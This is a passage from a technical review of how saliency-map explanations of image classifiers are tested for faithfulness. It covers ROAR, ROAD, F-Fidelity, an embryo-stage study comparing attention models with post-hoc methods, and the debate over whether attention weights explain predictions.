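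The methods in the last two rows combine 15 maps, each computed after adding random noise to the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps and averages them, while VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring, did not help. On Birdsnap, when SmoothGrad was applied to gradient maps and the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed, the new networks still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as with complete photographs.

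The basic methods did badly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed values. This put pixels with strongly negative gradients last, although the network's output is very sensitive to them. The formula of Simonyan and colleagues uses absolute values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps, which ranks pixels in the same order as absolute values, the maps did slightly better than random.

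It is still odd that SmoothGrad does so much worse than a random order, since even a map unrelated to the network should do about as well as random. SmoothGrad must either rank the useful pixels last or remove pixels in a way that helps the new network predict the label.

### The model tested is no longer the model explained

With retraining, the training and test images both contain mean-coloured pixels, so the network is no longer tested on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. But the accuracy is now measured on a new network, which may use evidence that the original one didn't use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may carry the same information.

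Redundant pixels can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose an image has three pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 both equal the label, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and pixel 3 is random. The original classifier uses only pixel 1. From most to least important, map A ranks the pixels 1, 3, 2, and map B ranks them 2, 1, 3. Map A is more faithful because its top-ranked pixel is the only one the classifier uses.

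| Classifier and map | Accuracy after one removal | Accuracy after two removals |
|---|---|---|
| Original, map A | 50% | 50% |
| Original, map B | 100% | 50% |
| Retrained, map A | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained, map B | 100% | 50% |

After the first removal with map A, the retrained classifier uses pixel 2, so accuracy does not fall even though the original classifier relied on the removed pixel. ROAR scores map B higher, while ordinary deletion scores map A higher. Hooker and colleagues expected redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is removed, so they tested several removal levels. Map B does produce that drop, but the drop cannot be used to tell which copy the original classifier relied on.

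The horse watermark would probably cause the same failure. A new classifier trained without the watermark could learn to recognise the horse, so its accuracy would hardly fall. Removing the horses would lower accuracy much more, because most of the horse photographs had no watermark. ROAR would then score a map that highlights the horse above one that highlights the watermark, even for the classifier that relied on the watermark.

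The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR have a similar problem. Each example has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. The label depends on whether a random number $z$ is positive, and feature $i$ is

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon$$

The weight $a_i$ is zero outside the four informative features, $\eta$ is noise that affects all 16, and $\epsilon$ is a small additional noise term. The team tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were removed, and the team concluded that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking. But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four, and a least-squares fit will normally do so.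 The original model's output would then depend on all 16 features. The ROAR result correctly showed that the 12 features carry no information about the label by themselves, but the quick fall without retraining may have accurately reflected the original model's dependence on them.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left ROAR out of their comparison in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* because, they argue, it measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas saliency methods are meant to show which pixels one particular model uses. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a data set. The retrained network need not resemble the one being explained, so ROAR could in principle compare a transformer's attention maps with a convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps on one scale. That scale would measure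 how much label information each set of maps removes, not how faithful the maps are to their models.

### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a perfect map marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch where the object was. A new network trained on these pictures can predict the label from the patch's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

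*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this leakage using mutual information, $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The mutual information between the input and the label limits the accuracy that any classifier can reach. For example, if there are two equally common classes and the input contains half a bit of information about the label, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

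Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and $X'$ the altered image. The image and mask together contain a fixed amount of information about the class, and one can count it starting from either of them:

$$I(C; X') + I(C; M \mid X') = I(C; M) + I(C; X' \mid M)$$

Rearranging gives the quantity that determines the new network's accuracy:

$$I(C; X') = \underbrace{I(C; X' \mid M)}_{\text{remaining pixels}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid X')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

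ROAR is meant to measure the first term, what the remaining pixels reveal. The mask term is what the shape of the hole reveals by itself. The mitigator, which is subtracted, is what the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the hole is plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and the whole mask term counts towards the score. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contribute nothing, the mask contributes one bit and the mitigator is zero, so the total is one bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill hid the hole completely, the mitigator would be one bit and the total would be zero.

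Rong and colleagues then measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network chose the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. Another small network identified almost without error which pixels the test had filled with the mean colour. The leakage is a good explanation for SmoothGrad's strange results in ROAR, though Rong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on Birdsnap or ImageNet.

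### ROAD: hiding the hole

Their remedy is a fill that makes the hole hard to see. Noisy linear imputation sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations are linked, so a program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages. Rong and colleagues also tried filling the holes with a generative network, which hid them better but sometimes invented features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat.

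The new fill reversed part of ROAR's ranking. Among the maps based on Integrated Gradients, again after retraining, SmoothGrad came last with the mean colour and first with the new fill. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which ranked highest in Hooker and colleagues' study, took the last two places with the new fill, but they stayed near the top when combined with guided backpropagation.

Rong and colleagues also found that this fill gave nearly the same ranking without retraining. They therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. ROAD also tests the original classifier, so the objection that ROAR tests a different model does not apply to it.

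The next table gives the rank correlations between versions of the test. A correlation of 1 means that two versions rank the eight methods in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. "Order of removal" compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, new fill | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, new fill |
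|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of removal, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Order of removal, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The case for skipping retraining holds on both data sets, but the improved agreement between the two orders does not extend to Food-101 when ROAD is used without retraining, as Rong and colleagues recommend. The correlation there drops from 0.32 to −0.03, which they describe as a slight decrease. They point out that the methods' curves are very close in this case, so small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

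Later tests were less favourable to ROAD. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues ran it with eight methods on two classifiers, one for aerial photographs and one for food, in both orders of removal. None of the correlations between the four rankings exceeded 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement, and ROAD was no more consistent than ordinary removal. They also object that the fill replaces the removed pixels with something meaningful, as in the husky and snow example.

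### Blurring a map improves its score

The shape of the removed region affects accuracy even when the hole is hidden, because some shapes destroy more information than others. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random removals on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total size, and neither used any knowledge of a classifier. With half the image gone, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after the scattered removal but only 28% after the rectangle. With 90% gone, they reached 62% and 5%.

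Hooker and colleagues' random baseline also consisted of scattered pixels. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels all over the image. The large lead of those two methods over the random baseline may therefore come partly from removing pixels in clumps. A randomly placed block of removed pixels would have been a useful second baseline.

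Song and colleagues next blurred existing maps slightly before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, gave inconclusive results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect for its own method, which matched Grad-CAM in ROAR once its maps were smoothed. A team can therefore improve its score without learning anything more about the model, although a blurred map could in principle be a better guide to which regions matter.

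### Fine-tuning on random holes

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep some retraining but prevent the network from learning the shapes of the maps. They copy the classifier and train the copy a little further on images with up to 10% of their pixels removed at random. The same copy then serves for every saliency method, which is much cheaper than ROAR. In the test, they take the $s$ pixels that a map ranks highest and remove a random selection of them, at most

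$$\min(0.5\,s,\; 0.1\,N)$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels in the image. They repeat this 50 times and average the loss of accuracy. The copy has seen holes of about this size before, but it has never seen a hole shaped by a map.

The fine-tuning worked well for one of the networks, a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing 10% of the pixels at random cut the ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%. The fine-tuned copy scored 73.1% on complete images and 73.0% on images with 10% of the pixels removed.

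Zheng and colleagues checked the test on maps whose correct order they knew. They took maps from an established method and replaced more and more of each with noise, in six steps from none to all. A valid test should rank the cleaner maps higher. The table shows agreement with this order, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse. "Partial removal" uses the same limited random removal as F-Fidelity but without the fine-tuning.

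| Network, data and original map | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
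| Vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards, with pure noise near the top. Leakage could produce this, since a Grad-CAM mask, unlike a noise mask, may reveal the class. But leakage can't be the only cause, because removing pixels without retraining also got the order mostly wrong.

F-Fidelity has the best or joint best score in all six rows, but partial removal without fine-tuning matches it in five, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels. The check is also easy, because it only requires telling a map from a noisier copy of itself. Ranking Grad-CAM against an attention map is harder, and nobody knows the correct order for those.

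F-Fidelity deals with leakage and greatly reduces the problem of unfamiliar images, but it still tests a modified model. The vision transformer's accuracy on complete CIFAR-100 images fell from 50.3% to 46.9% after fine-tuning, and Zheng and colleagues found that training with larger holes made the fine-tuned copy's predictions agree less with the original model's. Training on images with holes also encourages a network to use redundant evidence, which is how the retrained classifier in the three-pixel example began using pixel 2.

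One way to avoid needing a separate retrained copy is to train the model on inputs with parts hidden before anyone uses or explains it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for a language model by hiding random words during fine-tuning, and reports no loss of performance on 16 data sets. An image classifier could be trained the same way, with pixels removed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the ResNet would have lost almost no accuracy and the vision transformer about three points. With this training, deletion scores would describe the model in use, but the approach doesn't help with classifiers already trained only on intact images.

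## Attention models against post-hoc methods: the embryo-stage comparison

Most of the comparisons so far ranked several saliency maps of one classifier. Attention models are harder to add to the ranking because each is a separate classifier. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*, compared four attention models and five post-hoc methods using seven faithfulness tests.

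### Five classifiers and nine maps

Fertility clinics grow embryos for two to six days before choosing which to transfer. Some incubators have cameras that photograph each embryo at regular intervals, and embryologists judge its quality partly by when it reaches each stage of development. Gomez and colleagues used 704 of these time-lapse videos, half for training and half for testing. They kept a third of the frames, which gave them 29,843 images for training and validation and 28,282 for testing. The classifier assigns a single grayscale image to one of 16 stages, such as "4 cells" or "start of blastulation". The last stage has only 5 training images and 15 test images.

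All the classifiers build on ResNet-50, the convolutional network from the earlier experiments. The attention models are:

- B-CNN, in which an extra convolutional layer computes the attention map.
- ABN, whose attention module also learns to predict the class by itself.
- InterByParts, which learns prototypes of object parts and looks for them in the image.
- BR-NPA, the team's own model, which computes attention without any learned attention weights.

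The team left out vision transformers because their heads can draw on distant parts of the image, which makes them hard to interpret.

The post-hoc methods all explain a fifth classifier, a plain ResNet-50. RISE works as before, with 4,000 random masks. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also add up weighted feature maps, but they choose the weights without gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and records the class score, while Ablation-CAM switches feature maps off. The activation map, a simple baseline, is the unweighted average of the last layer's feature maps.

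### Seven tests of faithfulness

In the formulas below, $I$ is the image and $S$ is the map, enlarged to the image's size and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The function $c$ gives the score of the class the model originally predicted. In the step-by-step tests, $s_k$ is the importance of the $k$-th cell in the map's ranking, and $c_k$ is the class score just before the program changes that cell.

| Test | Procedure | Formula | Better |
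|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Black out cells, highest-ranked first | Area under $c_k / \max_j c_j$ | Low |
| Insertion | Start from a blurred image and restore cells, highest-ranked first | Area under $c_k / \max_j c_j$ | High |
| Deletion correlation (DC) | As in deletion | $\mathrm{corr}(s_k,\; c_k - c_{k+1})$ | High |
| Insertion correlation (IC) | As in insertion | $\mathrm{corr}(s_k,\; c_{k+1} - c_k)$ | High |
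| Increase in confidence (IIC) | Multiply the image by the map | 1 if $c(S \odot I) > c(I)$, otherwise 0 | High |
| Average drop (AD) | Multiply the image by the map | $\max(0,\; c(I) - c(S \odot I)) \,/\, c(I)$ | Low |
| Average drop in deletion (ADD) | Multiply the image by $1 - S$ | $\max(0,\; c(I) - c((1-S) \odot I)) \,/\, c(I)$ | High |

The last three tests use the map to dim parts of the image. IIC and AD darken everything outside the marked regions, while ADD darkens the marked regions themselves. The team averaged each score over 100 random test images. The five classifiers were about equally accurate, with accuracies between 70.2% and 71.3% when averaged per video over the whole test set.

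| Map | Deletion | DC | ADD | Insertion | IC | AD | IIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map | 0.134 | −0.174 | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.075 | 0.397 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.116 | −0.101 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.032 | 0.140 | 0.52 |
| RISE | 0.113 | −0.221 | 0.436 | 0.457 | −0.077 | 0.137 | 0.50 |
| Score-CAM | 0.108 | −0.123 | 0.362 | 0.315 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.52 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.095 | 0.272 | 0.328 | 0.329 | −0.071 | 0.111 | 0.57 |
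| ABN | 0.146 | −0.186 | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.136 | 0.591 | 0.12 |
| InterByParts | 0.088 | 0.196 | 0.879 | 0.115 | −0.255 | 0.901 | 0.08 |
| B-CNN | 0.077 | −0.208 | 0.482 | 0.221 | 0.124 | 0.491 | 0.13 |
| BR-NPA | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.887 | 0.261 | −0.146 | 0.910 | 0.04 |

### The tests disagree, and they disagree by type

Five maps each come first in at least one test. ABN is best in insertion correlation but worst in deletion, and BR-NPA is best in deletion but worst in average drop.

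Gomez and colleagues measured the disagreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If $P$ is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $T$ and $U$ the ties in only one test or only the other, then

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{P+Q+U}\,\sqrt{P+Q+T}}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The team found low agreement overall. The averages above give a tau of 0.87 between AD and IIC, which use the same darkened image, and 0.50 between AD and insertion. Tau is −0.17 between deletion and insertion, −0.44 between the two correlation tests, −0.61 between AD and ADD, and −0.70 between IIC and ADD. With only nine maps, values between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the last two are clear reversals.

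The team then ranked the nine maps separately for each image and plotted the rankings so that similar ones lay close together, using $-\log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau + 1)\right)$ as the distance. The tests fell into two clusters. The "Mask" group contains deletion, DC and ADD, which all cover the regions that the map marks. The "Highlight" group contains insertion, IC and AD, which all reveal them. The team added IIC to this group because it works the same way, though its yes-or-no result can't rank maps on a single image. These are the average ranks in each group, where 1 is best:

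| Map | Type | Mask tests | Highlight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-NPA | Attention | 1.67 | 8.00 |
| InterByParts | Attention | 2.33 | 8.50 |
| B-CNN | Attention | 4.33 | 5.50 |
| ABN | Attention | 6.67 | 5.50 |
| Ablation-CAM | Post-hoc | 4.33 | 3.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Post-hoc | 5.67 | 3.25 |
| Score-CAM | Post-hoc | 5.67 | 2.75 |
| RISE | Post-hoc | 6.67 | 3.75 |
| Activation map | Post-hoc | 7.67 | 4.75 |

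On the Highlight tests, every post-hoc method ranks above every attention model. On the Mask tests, attention models do better on average, with a mean rank of 3.75 against 6.0 for post-hoc methods, although one attention model, ABN, ranks below three of the post-hoc methods. The choice of test would therefore change which method to recommend, since BR-NPA ranks first on the Mask tests but next to last on the Highlight tests, where Score-CAM ranks first.

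The two correlation tests, DC and IC, do not contribute to this split, because the attention models' average rank in both is exactly 5, the midpoint of the scale. Among these models, BR-NPA and InterByParts do well in DC and badly in IC, while ABN and B-CNN do the reverse. Score-CAM's first place in AD deserves some caution, because the method builds its maps by masking the image and recording the class score, which is close to what AD measures.

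### Classifiers that fail whatever is covered

Gomez and colleagues explain the two groups by how the tests are scored. Mask tests cover the marked regions and count a lower class score as better, while Highlight tests reveal those regions and count a higher class score as better. They add that the effect of covering one region depends on which others are already covered, and that nobody yet understands this dependence well enough to settle on a measure.

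This explains why the tests form two groups, but not why one group should favour attention models. Some classifiers may lose their score under any kind of covering, which would make them do well on Mask tests and badly on Highlight tests with almost any map. AD and ADD can help check this because they darken opposite parts of the image. BR-NPA lost 91% of its class score with the parts its map left unmarked darkened, and 89% with the marked parts darkened. InterByParts lost 90% and 88%, while the plain network with Score-CAM's maps lost 11% and 36%. We would expect these figures if BR-NPA and InterByParts were simply more sensitive to darkening.

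Another explanation is more favorable to BR-NPA. If its map consists of a few small bright spots, AD darkens nearly the whole image, which would lower any classifier's score. ADD would darken only the spots, so a loss of 89% would mean that they contained the evidence the classifier used. The team did not measure how concentrated the embryo maps were, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

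The same three researchers had already scored maps on CUB-200, the bird photographs from the retraining experiments, and found a different pattern (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022, *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*). ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are two more attention models that compare parts of the image with learned prototypes. The last column, sparsity, measures how concentrated a map is.

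| Map | Type | Deletion | Insertion | DC | IC | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | Post-hoc | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.54 |
| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Post-hoc | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.73 |
| RISE | Post-hoc | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.63 |
| Score-CAM | Post-hoc | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 5.96 |
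| Activation map | Post-hoc | 0.0362 | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 4.04 |
| B-CNN | Attention | 0.0208 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 12.74 |
| BR-NPA | Attention | 0.0155 | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 16.02 |
| InterByParts | Attention | 0.0811 | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 6.56 |
| ProtoPNet | Attention | 0.2964 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| ProtoTree | Attention | 0.2122 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 13.75 |

On the birds, all five attention models beat all six post-hoc methods in insertion, a Highlight test. In deletion, a Mask test, the three lowest-ranked methods are all attention models. InterByParts ranks last in insertion on the embryos but second on the birds. The embryo finding that Mask tests favour attention models is therefore not a general rule.

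The shape of the maps doesn't explain the results either. Insertion doesn't simply favour spread-out maps, since the three most concentrated maps in the bird table, those of BR-NPA, ProtoTree and B-CNN, all beat every post-hoc method in it. The cause seems more likely to be how each trained classifier reacts to black or blurred regions, since that can change with the data.

### Tests that use the scores as well as the order

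The bird study's main criticism of deletion and insertion is that they use a map only to rank its cells. Gomez and colleagues took one Score-CAM map and sharpened it in several steps without changing the order of its cells. The resulting maps ranged from a broad glow to a small bright spot, and all had the same deletion and insertion scores.

They proposed three additional measures. Sparsity divides the highest importance score by the average:

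$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\text{mean}}}$$

Sparsity is 1 divided by the map's average value, after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. BR-NPA's sparsity of 16.02 on the birds corresponds to an average of about 0.06, and ProtoPNet's 2.18 to about 0.46. The other two measures are DC and IC, which the team describes as tests of calibration. In a perfectly calibrated map, a cell with twice the importance score of another has twice the effect on the class score.

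The four-patch image from the deletion example shows the difference. With the black fill, removing A, B, C and D in turn lowered the probability by 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Two maps can share that order but give the patches different scores:

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Deletion area | Sparsity | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.35 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 | 3.08 | 0.98 |

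The second map correctly shows that A matters far more than the others, and only DC scores it higher for being correct. Sparsity also scores the second map higher, but it doesn't take the classifier into account, so a single bright dot in a random place would get the highest possible sparsity.

DC still needs blacked-out images, so it also has the out-of-distribution problem. To check how serious this is, the team plotted the internal representations of 100 bird photographs during deletion next to those of 500 unaltered ones. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already well away from those of the unaltered photographs, though blurring moved them less.

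DC also depends on the order of removal. If several cells show the same evidence, removing the first may change nothing, and the score falls only when the last one is removed. High importance scores then coincide with small drops, and the correlation can turn negative, as it did for six of the nine embryo maps. RISE had the highest DC on the birds, 0.57, and the lowest on the embryos, −0.221. Nearly all the IC values on the birds are close to zero, which the team takes to mean that nobody had designed the maps for calibration. The values could equally mean that the test measures mostly noise.

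### What BR-NPA was meant to change

The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 are coarse. For the embryo images, cropped to 448 by 448 pixels, they have 14 by 14 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A cell may contain parts of both an object and the background, and enlarging the map smoothly only blurs it. Gomez, Ling and colleagues (2021) set out in *BR-NPA* to make attention maps finer without losing accuracy.

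They changed two of the network's later stages so that these no longer shrink the feature maps. This gives 56 by 56 cells on the embryo images, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. The network's pretrained filters then work at an unfamiliar scale, so the team trained it partly to imitate a coarser version of itself. A fixed procedure replaces the learned attention layer:

1. Find the cell whose feature vector is longest, on the assumption that long vectors influence the prediction most.
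2. Compare all the other cells' vectors with it and turn the similarities into weights that sum to one. These weights are the first attention map.
3. Average all the vectors with these weights to get one vector that represents the part.
4. Reduce the activity of cells similar to that part, and repeat until there are three parts.
5. Join the three vectors and pass them to the classification layer.

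The user gets three maps ranked by importance. The first might show a bird's head and the second its body. When the team trained extra classifiers on single parts, lower-ranked parts generally gave lower accuracy. This supports the order of the maps, though it doesn't show that every highlighted pixel matters.

Resolution affects each test differently. In deletion, a coarse map blacks out squares of 1,024 pixels, so it can't remove a small detail without removing its surroundings. A fine map uses squares of 64 pixels and can remove the detail alone, but it can also scatter small black squares over the image, which can disturb the classifier. For sparsity, if the evidence fits inside one small square, a fine map that marks only that square scores 3,136, while a coarse map can score at most 196. The same fine map does worse on AD because it leaves almost everything else dark. In DC, each step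 with a fine map changes so little of the image that noise can easily hide the effect.

In the embryo study, Gomez and colleagues also compared the maps of BR-NPA and Score-CAM by eye. At the stage when the nuclei of egg and sperm are visible, BR-NPA's map highlighted the nuclei, while Score-CAM's covered the whole embryo. At the full blastocyst stage, BR-NPA's map followed the embryo's wall, which forms around that time. Gomez and colleagues call these features biologically relevant, but add that the plain network may use them too, because its maps are too coarse to tell. High-resolution maps also don't require an attention model, as *Poly-CAM* (2022) introduces a post-hoc method that makes them for ordinary convolutional networks.

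### Comparing maps or comparing classifiers

In the embryo study, each attention map came from a different classifier, and the post-hoc maps all came from one other classifier. The team argued that because the classifiers were similarly accurate, accuracy could not explain the differences in faithfulness. That is reasonable, but classifiers with similar accuracy on complete images may still behave differently on darkened ones.

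Later work on embryo images found that two classifiers with similar accuracy on complete images can differ by 14 percentage points on the altered images used to compute faithfulness scores. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained the same ResNet-50 design in eight ways. With ordinary training, it classified 63.8% of complete images and 40.6% of altered images correctly. When training included altered images, the figures were 65.4% and 54.7%.

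The training also changed how consistent the rankings were. Gomez and Mouchère ranked 12 post-hoc methods separately for each test image and measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. On a set of car photographs, the ADD rankings had an alpha of 0.07 after ordinary training, so the ranking for one image barely predicted the ranking for another. Adding altered images to the training and using a loss function that discourages overconfidence raised alpha to 0.36. The same changes lowered alpha for AD from 0.61 to 0.50. The methods and the network design stayed the same, so the reliability of a test depends on how the classifier was trained.

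A little algebra separates the two things that a comparison mixes. Let $T(f, S)$ be the test score of map $S$ on attention model $f$, and $T(g, R)$ that of post-hoc map $R$ on plain network $g$. With a random map as a reference on each,

$$T(f,S) - T(g,R) = \big[T(f,S) - T(f,\text{rand})\big] - \big[T(g,R) - T(g,\text{rand})\big] + \big[T(f,\text{rand}) - T(g,\text{rand})\big]$$

The first two brackets show how much each map improves on chance for its own classifier. The third does not depend on either map. *EvalAttAI* (2023) removes it by reporting deletion and insertion relative to a map of random noise on the same model. The embryo study has no random maps, so the size of its third bracket is unknown. Subtracting the third bracket does not fully solve the problem, because a good map cannot beat a random one when the classifier fails after a few black squares, as happened with the breast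 scans.

The embryo team could have avoided the problem by running RISE on BR-NPA and comparing the result with BR-NPA's own attention map. Testing whether adding attention makes a model easier to explain requires two classifiers that differ as little as possible. *CA-Stream* (Torres, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this by replacing only the final averaging step of existing networks with attention, which preserved recognition performance. The paper reports better interpretability scores, but this change can also affect how the network reacts to altered images.

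### Three medical tasks judged by eye

Gonçalves, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Attention Mechanisms for Medical Applications*, asked whether attention blocks make medical classifiers more interpretable. They used three tasks with two classes each:

- Diabetic eye disease or a normal retina, with 2,334 training images.
- Malignant or benign skin lesions, with 19,593 training images.
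- Chest X-rays with or without fluid around the lungs, with 61,203 training images.

The embryo-stage comparison used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, each in three versions: plain, with an attention block that weights whole feature maps, and with an attention block that also weights regions of the image. It also included a small vision transformer. Each model was trained on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the data. Attention did not reliably improve accuracy, and with little data the plain networks often did better than the same networks with attention blocks.

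The team made all its maps with post-hoc methods instead of reading them from the attention weights. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation and the related DeepLIFT to the convolutional networks, and a version of relevance propagation adapted to the transformer's design to the transformer. They looked at the maps for 11 example images. This approach keeps the type of map nearly constant and varies the classifier, which is the opposite of the embryo study's problem. The team expected attention to make the maps more focused, but saw no apparent connection. Switching from one convolutional network to the other changed the maps drastically. The transformer's maps highlighted somewhat clearer regions, but the adapted version of relevance propagation may be the reason.

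Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were highly subjective and that no ground truth exists for a good visual explanation. Even the colour scheme, the transparency of the overlay and the treatment of negative scores can change what a viewer sees. *Poly-CAM*, by contrast, calls visual assessment "the golden standard" for comparing methods.

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that the field needs more objective measures and a clinician-validated standard for what the maps should look like. Comparing maps with such a standard would measure their plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

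## Attention weights as explanations

The embryo team scored attention maps as explanations, but researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. The debate began with text classifiers, which often have a single attention layer just before the output.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that turn each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$, give it a weight $\alpha_t$ and compute

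$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the learned weights of the output layer, and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. In their main models, an LSTM reads the text in both directions to produce the vectors, so each $h_t$ also contains information about other words.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output when they left out one word at a time. Across their data sets, the average Kendall's tau between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for an LSTM and from 0.50 to 0.79 for a simpler model that processes each word separately. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and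 Wallace blocked the gradients from passing through the attention layer, so the gradients don't include a word's effect on the weights themselves.

Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should give a different output. They kept the word vectors fixed and searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the class probabilities by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 0.69. For many texts, they found weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases. For hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the output,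 probably because a few words are enough to determine the label.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Poolpol and colleagues later used a similar method, attention masking, on image patches from the breast scans.

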